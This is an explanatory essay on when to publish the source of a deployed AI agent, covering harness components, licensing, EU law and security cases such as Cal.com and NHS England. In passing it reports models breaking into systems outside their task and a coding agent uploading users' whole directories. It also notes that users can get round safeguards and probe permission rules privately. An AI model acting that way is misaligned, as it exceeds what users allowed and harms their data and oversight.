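# When to release the source of a deployed AI system: publishing at once, in stages or later

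## What is released when the source of an AI system is released?

The source of an AI system is everything an outsider would need to read, rebuild and change it. For ordinary software that mostly means program code, which developers have published for decades under licences that let strangers reuse it. Much of what an AI system does, however, comes from a trained model, a huge set of numbers called weights that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. In 2023 "open-sourcing" an AI usually meant publishing the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the word in this sense, to cover a model's architecture and weights.

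Many of the systems now in use are agents. An agent is a language model inside a program, called a harness, that lets it take actions such as searching, sending messages or buying things without a person approving each one. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the code of eleven harnesses, most of them for writing software. It treats an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. A company that promises to release "the source" of its agent could therefore mean the model, the harness, or part of either.

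### A travel agent, taken apart

Suppose a company runs an assistant, built from standard parts, that reads a customer's email and books and pays for travel. The company hosts the assistant, meaning it runs on the company's own servers and customers use it through a website without holding a copy of the program.

Suppose a customer asks an AI system to get them to a meeting in Lisbon for under €600. The harness assembles a long text for the model. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains instructions that apply to every customer, such as to prefer direct flights and check the calendar before booking. The tool definitions follow, describing each available action (such as searching the mail, finding flights, booking or paying) and the details it needs. The customer's request and any notes from earlier sessions go at the end. The model returns text that names one of the tools,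 and the harness checks that request against its permission rules. Mail searches go through automatically, but a payment above a set sum needs the customer's confirmation. If the rules allow the action, the harness contacts the airline's or the bank's servers with a credential, a secret key that identifies the account, and adds the result to the text for the next round. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished. Configuration files set the remaining options, such as which model to call and how often to retry. A log, as defined in *Inference after coding agents* (2026), keeps every message, tool call and result.

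The loop at the centre of a coding agent is very short. It takes 18 lines in the research prototype that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined, has about 100 lines in total, and its reported scores on a standard coding benchmark are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. Most of the extra code in commercial products handles safety, user interface and extensions, so a company that publishes only its loop reveals very little to competitors or customers.

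What an outsider gets depends on the part, and also on whether the outsider reads it or runs it.

| Part of the travel agent | Gain from reading it | Gain from running it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | How text from a stranger's email reaches the model, and where the checks sit | A working shell for an agent, once the outsider adds a model and accounts |
| System prompt | The instructions behind each booking, including any that favour the company's partners | Similar behaviour from another model, with no guarantee of a match |
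| Tool definitions | The full list of actions open to the agent | The same reach, through the outsider's own airline and bank accounts |
| Permission rules | Which actions need no confirmation, and up to what sum | Unlimited private attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules |
| Configuration | The model's name and version, the limits, which safeguards are on | A copy set up like the company's |
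| Credentials | Nothing about the design | The power to act as the company or its customer until someone cancels the key |
| Logs | What the agent actually did, along with customers' private mail | Old cases to replay against a changed version |
| Model weights | Almost nothing by eye; a good deal with research tools | The model without the company's monitoring, and the freedom to retrain it |

Any real system keeps credentials and logs alongside its source, but they are not part of the source. Rebuilding the agent does not require the company's bank key, and the logs belong to the customers as much as to the company. A careless release can still include both the credentials and the logs.

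Someone who has read only the system prompt knows what the company wants from its agent, but can't tell which of those instructions are enforced. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) splits the harness into eight components and separates persistent instructions from permissions, because an instruction is only text that the model receives. If "never spend more than €600" is in the prompt, the model may or may not follow it. If the limit is in the permission rules, the harness blocks any payment above it. The paper also separates permissions from the sandbox, the technical boundary around what the program can reach at all. An unauthorised payment can still go out through a sandbox that is working correctly.

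The company may have trained its own model, in which case the weights count as part of its source. More likely, it pays by use for a model that runs on another firm's servers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that almost all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Only the leading American AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Most companies that deploy an agent therefore have no weights to release. They can publish their harness, which includes the code that calls the model but not the model itself.

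That is still a lot to publish, because the harness changes what the same model does. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-app programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite a preliminary OpenAI result that its models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold under the production harness and system prompt, compared with the research set-up. The second figure comes from a single evaluation that OpenAI built after an incident of its own, so it can't be assumed to apply generally. Both results suggest that an outsider with only the weights, or only the harness, would have to guess how the deployed agent behaves.

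### Open source, source-available, open weights

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source, requires four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Its definition for AI applies these freedoms to whole systems and to their individual parts. To meet the definition, the developer of a system trained on data has to publish the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

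Two terms cover releases that fall short of this. Source-available code is code that the public can read under a licence that restricts its use. Open weights are weights that anyone can download, whatever else the developer publishes.

Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has open weights but is not open source. Anyone can download the weights, but the Moonshot AI licence restricts their use. A business that sells access to language models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement before any commercial use, and very large products must display the model's name. An open-source licence would allow use for any purpose without asking permission. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credited the company with keeping to "open weight" in its own materials. But Fortune (2026) quoted the launch announcement as calling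 K3 Moonshot's "most powerful open-source coding model to date". Because the terms are used so loosely, readers can safely rely only on the licence.

A single system can carry several of these labels. The travel company might put its harness under an open-source licence, let the public read its permission rules under a restrictive one, keep the system prompt private and rent a closed model. It could then truthfully advertise an open-source harness, even though customers could not check whether the prompt steers them towards particular hotels. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by treating the licence as an attribute of each component. It also distinguishes an open model from an open system, since a system includes things that a model release leaves out, such as prompts and usage records.

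Real products already come in such mixtures. Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), launched in May 2026 as a closed program. In July users discovered that it could upload the entire directory they ran it in, and a day later the company published the code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026), readers can follow the harness from assembling the model's input to executing its tool calls, and can compile it and connect their own model. The prompts for the Grok chat assistant are in a separate xAI repository under a different open-source licence. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented, seven had an open harness or framework and 23 were fully closed.

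### What a developer can take back

While the travel agent runs only on the company's servers, the company can close an account, rewrite the prompt, repair a fault for every customer at once, or switch the whole system off. After publication, it has no such control over copies that others have taken. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that a model's host can revoke access, whereas downloads are hard to track and their holders can disable the safety controls. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes this loss of control in a formal model of release, where publishing weights carries a one-off cost because nobody can recall the copies. Both works concern weights, but the point applies fully to an agent's code and prompts, which are much smaller files and so even easier to copy.

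A developer cannot withdraw source code it has already published, even if it stops publishing new versions. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI has an open-source harness, but in June 2026 Google ended the service for its consumer tiers and moved them to a successor whose code it does not publish. Barbaste and colleagues could still study the last open versions, and Alibaba maintains a coding agent that began as a copy of the Gemini code. Source code released by accident cannot be withdrawn either. Anthropic had not published the source of its agent Claude Code when a copy got out in March 2026, and a community project that rebuilt its architecture drew about 100,000 GitHub stars within days.

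The contrast has limits that vary by part. A leaked credential is easy to deal with because the bank can cancel the key, which makes the copies useless. A flaw in the published permission rules is harder because the company can fix its own service the same day, but other people's copies keep the flaw until their owners update them. Customers' mail that has leaked in a log can't be made private again. Hosting lets the company withdraw access to the agent, but shutting the agent down doesn't undo what it has already done, such as buying flights.

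A company that is waiting to publish its source can still do so later, but it can't undo publication if it turns out to have published too early. This alone doesn't show that waiting is better, because a delay may do users and defenders a lot of harm.

### Four dates

Commey recommends recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the day hosted access opens, the day the weights become available, and the day a particular user can run them. News reports often treat these as a single event. Meta announced Llama 3.1 and released its weights on the same day, but OpenAI released the weights of the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing the model.

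Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and opened its hosted service on 16 July 2026, then released the weights on 27 July. In the eleven days between, customers could use the model, but outsiders could not inspect its weights, retrain it or run it privately. Fortune nevertheless described K3 at its launch as the largest open-weight model "available today". Days later, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the page reserved for the download, still showed a countdown to 27 July.

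The fourth date differs between users. The K3 files take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 specialised chips. One user ran the model on 16 Nvidia H200s, according to the deployment report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, after a memory bug had ruled out one of the two standard programs for serving it. A small hospital could not run either setup. It could buy access from one of the seven hosting companies that Willison found offering K3, but its data would then leave the building, which may be what it wanted to avoid.

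The obstacles to using an agent's code are different. The travel agent's harness would run on a laptop, but a stranger who wanted a working copy would still need a model, permission to read somebody's mail, a contract with a booking service and a way to pay. Collecting these might take anywhere from an afternoon to several months. Reading the code requires none of them, so a security researcher or a thief can start looking for a hole in the permission rules on the day of publication. How slowly people put published weights to use is therefore a poor guide to how quickly they could learn from a published harness.

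### The choices

The travel company has five broad options. It can publish everything at once, or never publish. It can publish in stages, perhaps starting with the tool definitions and permission rules and leaving the full harness for later. It can set a date, for example through a licence that becomes an open-source one after a fixed period. Or it can set conditions, such as a clean result from an outside security test, and publish when it has met them. It can also choose differently for each part, but it should never publish the credentials. If it doesn't publish everything at once, customers can still use the hosted agent in the meantime, but they have to wait to check how it works and to run it without the company.

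## Why do open-source developers advise publishing from the start?

Open-source developers' standard answer to the travel company's choice is to publish from the first day of work, before the program does anything useful. Fogel (2022) makes the argument most fully in *Producing Open Source Software*, drawing on years as a founding developer of Subversion, a program for tracking changes to code. 18F, a software team inside the US government, gave the same advice in 2014. Both were writing about ordinary software and argued from experience and anecdote. Neither gives figures comparing projects published early with those published late.

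### How waiting makes publication harder

Fogel's argument starts from a choice that programmers face all the time, which is whether to do a job in a way that would cause no problems if the code were published. Suppose someone at the travel company needs the agent to log in to an airline's test system. They can keep the password in a separate file that never leaves the company, or paste it into the code. Pasting it takes a few seconds and works just as well at first.

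Fogel thinks even well-meaning programmers will sometimes take shortcuts, because a bug that a tester reported this morning is more pressing than a publication that might happen next year. Nobody outside the project can see the shortcuts, so nobody complains about them.

These shortcuts accumulate, and Fogel lists what teams tend to find when they prepare a release: customers' passwords and settings, test data made from confidential records, bug reports with private details, rude comments about a client's latest request, libraries whose licences don't permit open-source distribution, and a build process that works only on the company's own machines. An agent can contain private material in other places too. The travel company's developers may have tested a new system prompt on real customers' emails and saved the emails next to the code, and the tool definitions may contain the address of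 a partner's private booking service.

Suppose a team saves 20 changes a week, and one in 20 contains something unpublishable. There will be 52 such items after a year and 156 after three. Someone has to find them all, including those in old versions of the code. Version-control software keeps those versions, so a password deleted from the current file remains in the earlier ones.

The team must also decide whether to clean the whole history or publish only the latest version without that history, which Fogel calls a "top-skim". Fogel considers both options defensible, and sees that as part of the problem because it gives the team one more thing to argue about. Some teams reverse their decision several times before the release.

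A team that works in public from the beginning reveals its flaws a few at a time and can fix them as they come up. If a team instead opens three years of private work in one day, critics can go through all of it at once, which Fogel calls an exposure event. The flaws may be no worse than those of a project that was always public, but they make a worse impression together. Fogel also warns that the developers, who wrote the code under business pressures that outsiders know nothing about, may start to feel under siege.

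The argument also assumes that working in public takes little extra effort. Developers often put it off because they imagine strangers interrupting them with questions. Fogel's reply is "You open source your code, not your time." A team can publish everything and still refuse outside changes, ignore bug reports and leave questions unanswered. If that is right, publishing from the start lets a team avoid the clean-up and the exposure event with almost no extra work.

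The case for publishing from the start depends mostly on the claim that programmers can't help taking shortcuts in private, because a team that kept its private code publishable at all times would have nothing to clean up and could open it whenever it liked. 18F suggests that good habits are easier to keep in public, since developers who know that anyone could look will write more comments, keep settings out of the code and be much less likely to save a password there. That seems plausible, but mistakes in public are also worse, because thieves can use a password as soon as it appears in a public project, while the same mistake in a private one may do no harm if somebody catches it before the release.

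### Readers and contributors

18F reassures nervous developers that "No one's going to read your code", because most code is boring. Fogel expects problems to come to light sooner in public because more people are looking. The two claims pull against each other, but they fit together if readership grows with use. A new project then gets the discipline of possible readers, and a popular one gets actual readers. It would follow that the size of an exposure event depends on how well known the product is as well as on how much code has piled up. A forgotten tool can open ten years of bad code without anyone noticing. (AI that searches code for flaws makes the reassurance weaker, since it can go through boring code as easily as any other.)

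Most of Fogel's evidence that outside readers help comes from Subversion. Its founders had been thinking about some hard design problems for several months and doubted that anyone on their new mailing list could add much, so they discussed them by private email. An observer asked them to move the discussion to the list. They did, with some eye-rolling, and were stunned by the response, which included many ideas that had never occurred to them. The public discussion took longer, but Fogel judged it well worth the time.

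The Subversion project didn't regularly review changes until one developer, Greg Stein, began to review every one as it came in. He immediately caught bugs that would otherwise have been missed, and the other developers began doing the same. Fogel adds that people care most about comments on work they have just done, and may barely remember that work six months later. This is better evidence for quick review than for openness, since a private company can have its own staff check every change, though they can't supply the view of someone who uses the program in a way the company never considered.

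Contributors are a less certain benefit of publishing early. Subversion attracted active participants with a design document and no running code, but it also had well-connected founders, an employer paying for the work and a lot of publicity. Fogel writes that after a typical announcement, a few people ask questions, a few more join the mailing list, and little else changes, though participation builds slowly. A company that publishes in the hope of free labour will probably be disappointed, at least for the first year or so.

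How much a delay reduces contributions is also unclear. Schoen, Vasile and Fogel (2024), in *Delayed Open Source Publication*, a survey for the Open Source Initiative, suspect the benefits of open source shrink as the delay grows. They think that people may be less willing to contribute under restrictive terms and that the legal status of contributions is more complicated. But they leave the size of the effect to future research and note that HashiCorp, which moved its popular infrastructure tools from open source to delayed open-source publication, still receives some outside code.

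### Five reasons for starting closed

Schoen and colleagues also list the reasons they have seen for starting closed with a plan to open later. Some developers are ashamed of poor code. Others worry that readers might find security flaws in unaudited source, haven't chosen a licence, need permission from other copyright holders, or want to set up a community, governance or a legal entity first. The survey doesn't report how common each reason is.

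Waiting helps least when a team is embarrassed by its code. If Fogel is right about shortcuts, private code gets worse unless someone makes time to clean it up, and other work usually seems more urgent. The team can also publish the code without announcing it. Fogel asks only that a project be presentable before the team announces it, and the team can do that cleanup in public.

The lack of a governance structure is also a weak reason to delay publication. Publication gives strangers no right to change the company's own copy, so the company can decide later who may. A community is unlikely to form around code that its members can't read. A foundation that will own the copyright may take months to set up, but the present owner can license the code in the meantime.

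An undecided licence does justify a pause, because a company that regrets a permissive licence can't withdraw it from copies people already have. The pause can be short, though. Fogel says the choice usually depends on whether the owner minds the code being used in proprietary programs. An owner who doesn't mind can use an MIT-style licence, which permits almost anything, and one who does can use the GNU General Public License, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source. A long wait can narrow the choice, since developers may meanwhile build on libraries whose terms conflict with the licence the company later wants.

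Other people's rights can stop a company from publishing some of its code. If the travel company licensed its booking library from a supplier, it can't publish that library until the supplier agrees. It has to wait, write a replacement or leave the library out. Waiting works only if someone is asking for permission, and the company will also have to ask any suppliers it adds in the meantime.

Security is the best of the five reasons to wait, provided that someone is going to audit the code. If an auditor will spend the next two months on it and the team will fix what the auditor finds, waiting two months or a bit more removes flaws that attackers could otherwise have found by reading the code. If nobody has booked an audit, the team will have written more unaudited code by the end of those two months, and the exposure event will be larger. Fogel's book also allows some secrecy when a vulnerability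 is reported, with developers working on the fix quietly and then distributing it in public, but this hides one flaw for a short time and leaves the rest of the code open.

For most of these reasons, a delay helps only if someone uses the time for a specific task. Schoen and colleagues note that projects don't always publish when they say they intend to. A promise to publish "when the outside audit is finished in March" is easier to believe and check than a promise to publish "when the code is ready".

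### Is delayed source open source?

While preparing the survey, Schoen (2023) posted *Query on "delayed open source" licensing* to the Open Source Initiative's public mailing list, asking for examples of delayed release and quoting Fogel's assurance that the paper would take no position on whether the practice was desirable. Bradley Kuhn (2023), who had worked in free software for 30 years, was annoyed and replied that delayed release is a proprietary model, clearly bad for consumers, and that staying neutral about it amounts to tacit support. Josh Berkus (2023) objected that researchers who start from a conclusion produce shoddy research. Kuhn accepted the general point but still wanted the Initiative to spend its money on advocacy and leave such studies to academics.

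Russell Nelson (2023) was more relaxed about timing, and thought that open source that arrives late is still no bad thing. Nelson concluded that being proprietary "is its own punishment", because a company that withholds its code loses outsiders' improvements. Nelson once wrote a network driver and learned that the Pep Boys were using it only when a floppy disk with their valuable improvements came in the post.

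Nelson describes what the developer loses, which doesn't answer Kuhn's complaint about what users lose. A customer who can't inspect or repair a program for three years isn't compensated by the fact that the developer also misses out on some free improvements.

In a later message Nelson argued that anyone who develops open-source software "in a cathedral manner", working in private and publishing only finished versions, is also delaying. The only difference is that these developers don't distribute the version they are working on. That difference matters a great deal for a deployed system, because people already rely on it, while nobody else relies on a private draft. The travel company's customers, for example, have already given its agent access to their mail.

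There was much less disagreement about whether delayed source should be called open source. Schoen assumed in the opening message that the licences used for a delay are not open-source licences. Jim Jagielski (2023) agreed with Kuhn that delayed source is not open source and wanted the Initiative to oppose misuse of the term. Stefano Maffulli (2023), then its executive director, answered that the Initiative had only soft power. It had publicly objected when Meta described the licence of its Llama 2 model as open source, but many people in AI kept calling the model open source.

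So even if the travel company promises to open its harness in 2028, the harness is not open source in 2026. Until 2028, customers have only the rights the interim licence gives them.

### What the label is worth under EU law

The label also has legal consequences in the European Union, though they are small for most agents. Article 2(12) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5, which bans certain practices, or Article 50, which imposes transparency duties. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

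The exception for Article 50 covers most agents that deal with people. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design such systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to put machine-readable marks on much of what generative systems produce. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* names AI agents among the systems that interact directly with people. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply these duties to free and paid services alike, and the law firm William Fry concludes that open-source systems "remain fully subject to Article 50". The travel agent converses with its customers, so the company would have the same duties whether or not it published the source.

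An agent that only exchanges data with other machines might fall outside Article 50 and so qualify for the exemption. It would gain very little, because the Act imposes few duties on a system that isn't banned, high-risk or subject to the transparency rules. The main one left seems to be supporting AI literacy among staff, a duty that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had just softened. The same regulation gives open releases a slightly different concession under its new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. When users get round a system's safeguards, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system.

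Developers of general-purpose models, the kind that agents run on, have more to gain. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) list three exemptions for developers who publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators, provide documentation to companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The exemptions don't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for those with high-impact capabilities.

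The Commission does not count a licence as open if it limits use to research, bans redistribution, or requires a separate licence above a certain scale or for particular commercial uses. By that standard, Kimi K3's licence would not qualify, because it sets special terms for large businesses. Unlike the Open Source Initiative, which requires licences to allow use for any purpose, the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights.

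The exemption also doesn't apply if the developer is the model's only host and charges for access, because the Commission then counts the model as monetised. A company that sells access to its own model while promising to release the weights later is in this position. It has to write the documentation before it releases the weights, so after release the exemption only spares it from keeping the documentation up to date.

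The travel company rents its model, so it has none of these duties and loses almost nothing under EU law by waiting to publish. Publishing at once would spare a developer with its own model some paperwork, but only if the model is below the systemic-risk level.

### An agent that already has users

Fogel and 18F mainly address people who are about to begin, but the travel company has already worked in private for three years. By the made-up figures from earlier, it has accumulated 156 unpublishable items. If it waits another month, it will have about 160, or fewer than 156 if it stops taking shortcuts and starts clearing the old ones. The claim that waiting makes publication harder still applies to a company that carries on as before, but it is much weaker for one that sets a date, gives its developers time to clean up, and has them write new code as if strangers were already reading it.

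Gradual exposure is no longer possible either. When a project starts in public, its developers make their early mistakes before anyone relies on it. The travel agent will already have access to customers' mail and money when its source is published, whether all at once or in a few large pieces. Fogel's exposure event mostly hurts the developers' reputation, but a hole in the agent's permission rules could cost customers money on the day of publication. 18F's reassurance about boring code doesn't help, because a thief would have a good reason to read the agent's code.

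The value of outside review is harder to judge. Customers of a closed agent can't easily tell what it does with their data, and published source would help. Grok Build's users might well have discovered its directory uploads sooner if they'd had the code. But outsiders wouldn't get the rented model with the harness, and they can't replay the company's private logs to test a fix. Although they could probably spot a missing check in the permission rules, they would find it much harder to show that a new system prompt leads to better bookings.

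The premise that openness takes little effort applies least well to a deployed agent. The travel company can follow Fogel's advice and ignore a stranger who asks for a new feature, but it can't ignore one who has found a way to make the agent pay without the customer's confirmation. It therefore needs people ready to read such reports and fix the faults from the day it publishes the source.

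## Does keeping the source private protect a running system?

While the travel agent's harness is private, an attacker has to look for vulnerabilities without seeing the source. The security argument for waiting is that publication would make those vulnerabilities easier to find in a system that already holds people's data, so the owner should fix them first.

AI has made this question more urgent. Pumfleet points out in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that finding flaws used to take a skilled person a lot of time, and that people don't have the patience to find everything. An AI model can now search a whole public codebase cheaply and systematically. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that people had missed for decades in a heavily vetted open-source operating system.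 The 1,000 runs cost $20,000 in computing.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that look after critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the organisations were to repair flaws in their software before similar models became widely available. A period in which selected defenders have access before the public is called a defender-first window.

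That spring two organisations with live systems, the scheduling company Cal.com and NHS England, made previously public code private. Both cases concern ordinary software, with no agents or weights. A harness is ordinary software too, so the evidence about flaws in code applies to it fairly well, but neither case provides evidence about how a model reacts to a stranger's text.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

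People who object to this kind of secrecy usually appeal to a principle from 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. Gantmann and Akhawe give them in English in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents can change the key whenever they like. If a cipher meets both requirements and the enemy captures its manual, the army can issue a new key and keep using the cipher.

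METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* gives two reasons for the principle. Relying entirely on a secret method is risky because secrets are hard to keep and methods are hard to change. Small mistakes are also easy to make when designing a cipher, and open evaluation is more likely to catch them.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. A company can follow this principle without publishing any code, but it violates it if it relies only on the code's secrecy, even if nothing ever leaks. The principle also doesn't imply that publishing a faulty design is harmless. An army that finds a weakness in its cipher, for example, has no reason to reveal how the cipher works before replacing it.

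Most running programs don't meet the standard. A cipher is small enough for experts to study for years, while a booking service may have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, with changes every week. Its undiscovered flaws are in effect secrets, but the owner can't replace them like a key until someone finds them. So the principle rules out designing a system to depend on secrecy, but doesn't settle what to do in the short term with a running system that turns out to depend on it.

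Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget the part about replacing the key. The travel company can apply that part by imagining that someone steals the whole harness tonight and asking which protections would still work tomorrow. The bank can cancel the credential, and the €600 limit in the permission rules still holds. But if strangers stay out of a staff-only booking page only because they don't know it exists, the company has to rebuild that protection.

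British government standards let teams keep some anti-fraud code closed. The payment amount that triggers the travel company's fraud check is useful only while thieves don't know it. The company can treat that amount like a secret key, keeping it in a private configuration file and changing it from time to time, and still publish the code that applies it.

### Cal.com

Cal.com makes appointment-booking software, and for five years it was one of the better-known companies to develop such software in public. On 14 April 2026 it announced that it was moving its production code, the version that serves its customers, to a private repository. Co-founder Bailey Pumfleet compared open code to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault" and said that staying open would put customers' data at significant risk.

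Pumfleet's other reason was that Cal.com could not get a reliable answer about whether its code was secure, because several startups now sell AI security scanners and each finds different flaws. In May, Pumfleet discussed the decision on stage with the chief executive of Tailscale, a network-security company, and added that Cal.com had no access to Mythos and so no good opportunity to defend itself against it. The chief executive posted the transcript as *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (apenwarr, 2026).

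Cal.com left a reduced version of its source public. According to Williams in *Moving to closed-source*, the old public repository became Cal.diy, which keeps the scheduling engine, the booking system and the framework for add-on apps. Cal.com removed the features it sells to businesses, including team accounts, automated reminders, analytics and company-wide sign-on. It also changed the licence from the AGPL, which requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to share the source, to the much more permissive MIT licence. Former interns maintain Cal.diy, while Cal.com's own engineers work on the commercial product.

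The split follows the company's price list at least as closely as it follows the security risk, so the motive may be partly commercial, though the security reason could still be sincere. Pumfleet writes that the production code had already diverged significantly from the open version, with major rewrites of how it handles log-ins and data, which are the parts an attacker would most want to read. Some outsiders can still read them, because business customers who run their own copies get the commercial edition through a private repository, according to AlternativeTo's *Cal.com is going closed source with a major shift*. Cal.com has therefore limited access to readers it can identify, and it depends on none of them leaking the code.

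Pumfleet hoped that Cal.com could return to open source "one day", but gave no date or condition. The company has shown no sign of returning so far. In November 2026 OpenAlternative's directory entry *Cal.com* still listed Cal.diy as the community edition. Pumfleet's own argument makes a return difficult, because if no tool can establish that the code is secure, the company can't use a test result to decide when to reopen. The company could set a more modest condition, such as a month in which three different scanners find no new serious problems.

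### NHS England and the Government Digital Service

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had hundreds of public repositories and a written policy that new code should be open. HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health managers, traced NHS England's change of approach to a warning from Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, director of the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit with early access to Mythos. Harbuz reported vulnerabilities that the lab had found in open-source software used by the NHS. Harbuz said that they were not unique to the NHS but could seriously affect services used by the public.

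On 29 April NHS England issued internal guidance, SDLC-8, that required all repositories to be private by default from 11 May. Teams had until 6 May to request an exemption. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes the reasoning that public repositories make it easier for AI models to take in code, system designs and configuration details that someone could exploit. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary while NHS England assessed the effect of new models. NHS England gave no end date when The Register asked for one (*NHS to close-source hundreds of GitHub repos over AI, security concerns*, 2026).

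Saif Abed, a health cybersecurity adviser, told Digital Health News that this was a sensible temporary step, but he expected a published threat assessment and a funded plan to follow. Harbuz, who had raised the alarm, told HSJ that restricting access "will not improve security". Sources inside the NHS told The Register that very few of the repositories contained anything sensitive. Many held documentation, diagrams or internal tools, such as an app for managing clinic times.

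Mythos may have hastened a move away from open source that was already under way. Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025) appeared four months before the model was announced. NHS England described the removal as a routine clean-up, but someone working with the organisation blamed security concerns and a lack of capacity to maintain open-source software. A shortage of maintainers leaves flaws unrepaired whether the source is public or private.

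The Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for digital work across the British government, replied on 14 May without naming the NHS. Its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, accepts that source code helps attackers because it reduces their uncertainty and speeds up their analysis, and that AI may increase this advantage. GDS judges that the advantage usually matters much less than whether the system has weaknesses at all and how quickly its owner can fix them, so it advises departments to keep code open by default. A team that wants an exception should write a short threat model stating who the attacker is, what publication would add, and how harm could realistically follow. The exception should be narrow and expire unless someone approves it again.

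GDS also sets a minimum standard for systems with public code. Each must have a named owner, a way for outsiders to report flaws, and agreed deadlines for serious repairs, and its repository must contain no secrets. If a team can't meet this standard, its leaders should find the staff or retire the system, not just hide the code.

That is sound advice about maintenance, but GDS gives no measurement of how much faster an attacker works when they have the source. It refers to "user research" and calls the effect modest. The whole dispute depends on the size of that effect, and GDS, Cal.com and NHS England are all relying on judgement to estimate it.

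The guidance changed little at NHS England. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026), a brief for the Open Source Security Foundation, notes that NHS England has considerable independence and that nobody enforces GDS standards consistently. By 17 May, different counts put the number of closed repositories anywhere from nearly 200 to over 850. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reported no sign of a reversal as of 23 November. At least 152 more repositories across four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from their public addresses since the start of September, and about a third of the total had gone since May. Some may have moved elsewhere. The missing repositories include code for vaccination and screening services, but also code that produces health statistics, which seems unlikely to give attackers a way into a hospital's systems.

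In September, four months after the NHS order, the housing ministry in the same government made the opposite choice. It published the code for a system it had built to manage Homes for Ukraine data, which had been live for about a year. Stevens (2026), in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source*, admits that working in the open is daunting, and gives savings for other public bodies as the main reason to do it. The ministry still allows exceptions for security, and one case can't show that publishing was safe.

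### Defenders have the same tools

GDS and others answer the security argument by saying that defenders can also use AI to find flaws. That's true, but a company can scan its own code without publishing it. While the source is private, only the owner can search all of it, and publication ends that advantage. The reply therefore counts against keeping the source private for good, since the owner can find and fix the flaws, but it supports a short wait before release so that the owner has time to do so.

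The reply also assumes that defenders can get good tools. In April Cal.com could not get the best one. By August Anthropic had made its successor, Claude Mythos 5, available in a security product and was preparing to offer it through other companies' defence tools, so a company in Cal.com's position could now get a good tool more easily. Attackers' access is improving as well. Kimmich and John cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, published in July 2026, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models from four months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Kimmich and John conclude that a closure prompted by one powerful model is soon out of date. That is true if the owner is waiting for the danger to pass, because it won't. If the owner is using the closure to make repairs, the short lag is a reason to make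 them quickly.

In the discussion with Pumfleet, apenwarr was more hopeful about where this leads. Most software has never had a security review, and AI can now examine every change to a program. If people cared enough about security, which apenwarr admitted "is a stretch", software could become much harder to attack. But apenwarr also expected the strongest models to become more expensive, so that developers of widely used infrastructure would pay for them and small teams couldn't afford to. Small teams, apenwarr advised, should keep their home-made tools off the public internet, but a travel agent that has to serve customers online can't do that.

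### Who pays for the search?

Publishing the source lets other people share the cost of checking it for flaws. Suppose a thorough search costs $20,000 and 100 businesses run the same harness. They could pay $200 each, while a company with private code would pay the full $20,000. But an attacker who spends $20,000 searching the shared harness can use any flaws they find against all 100 businesses.

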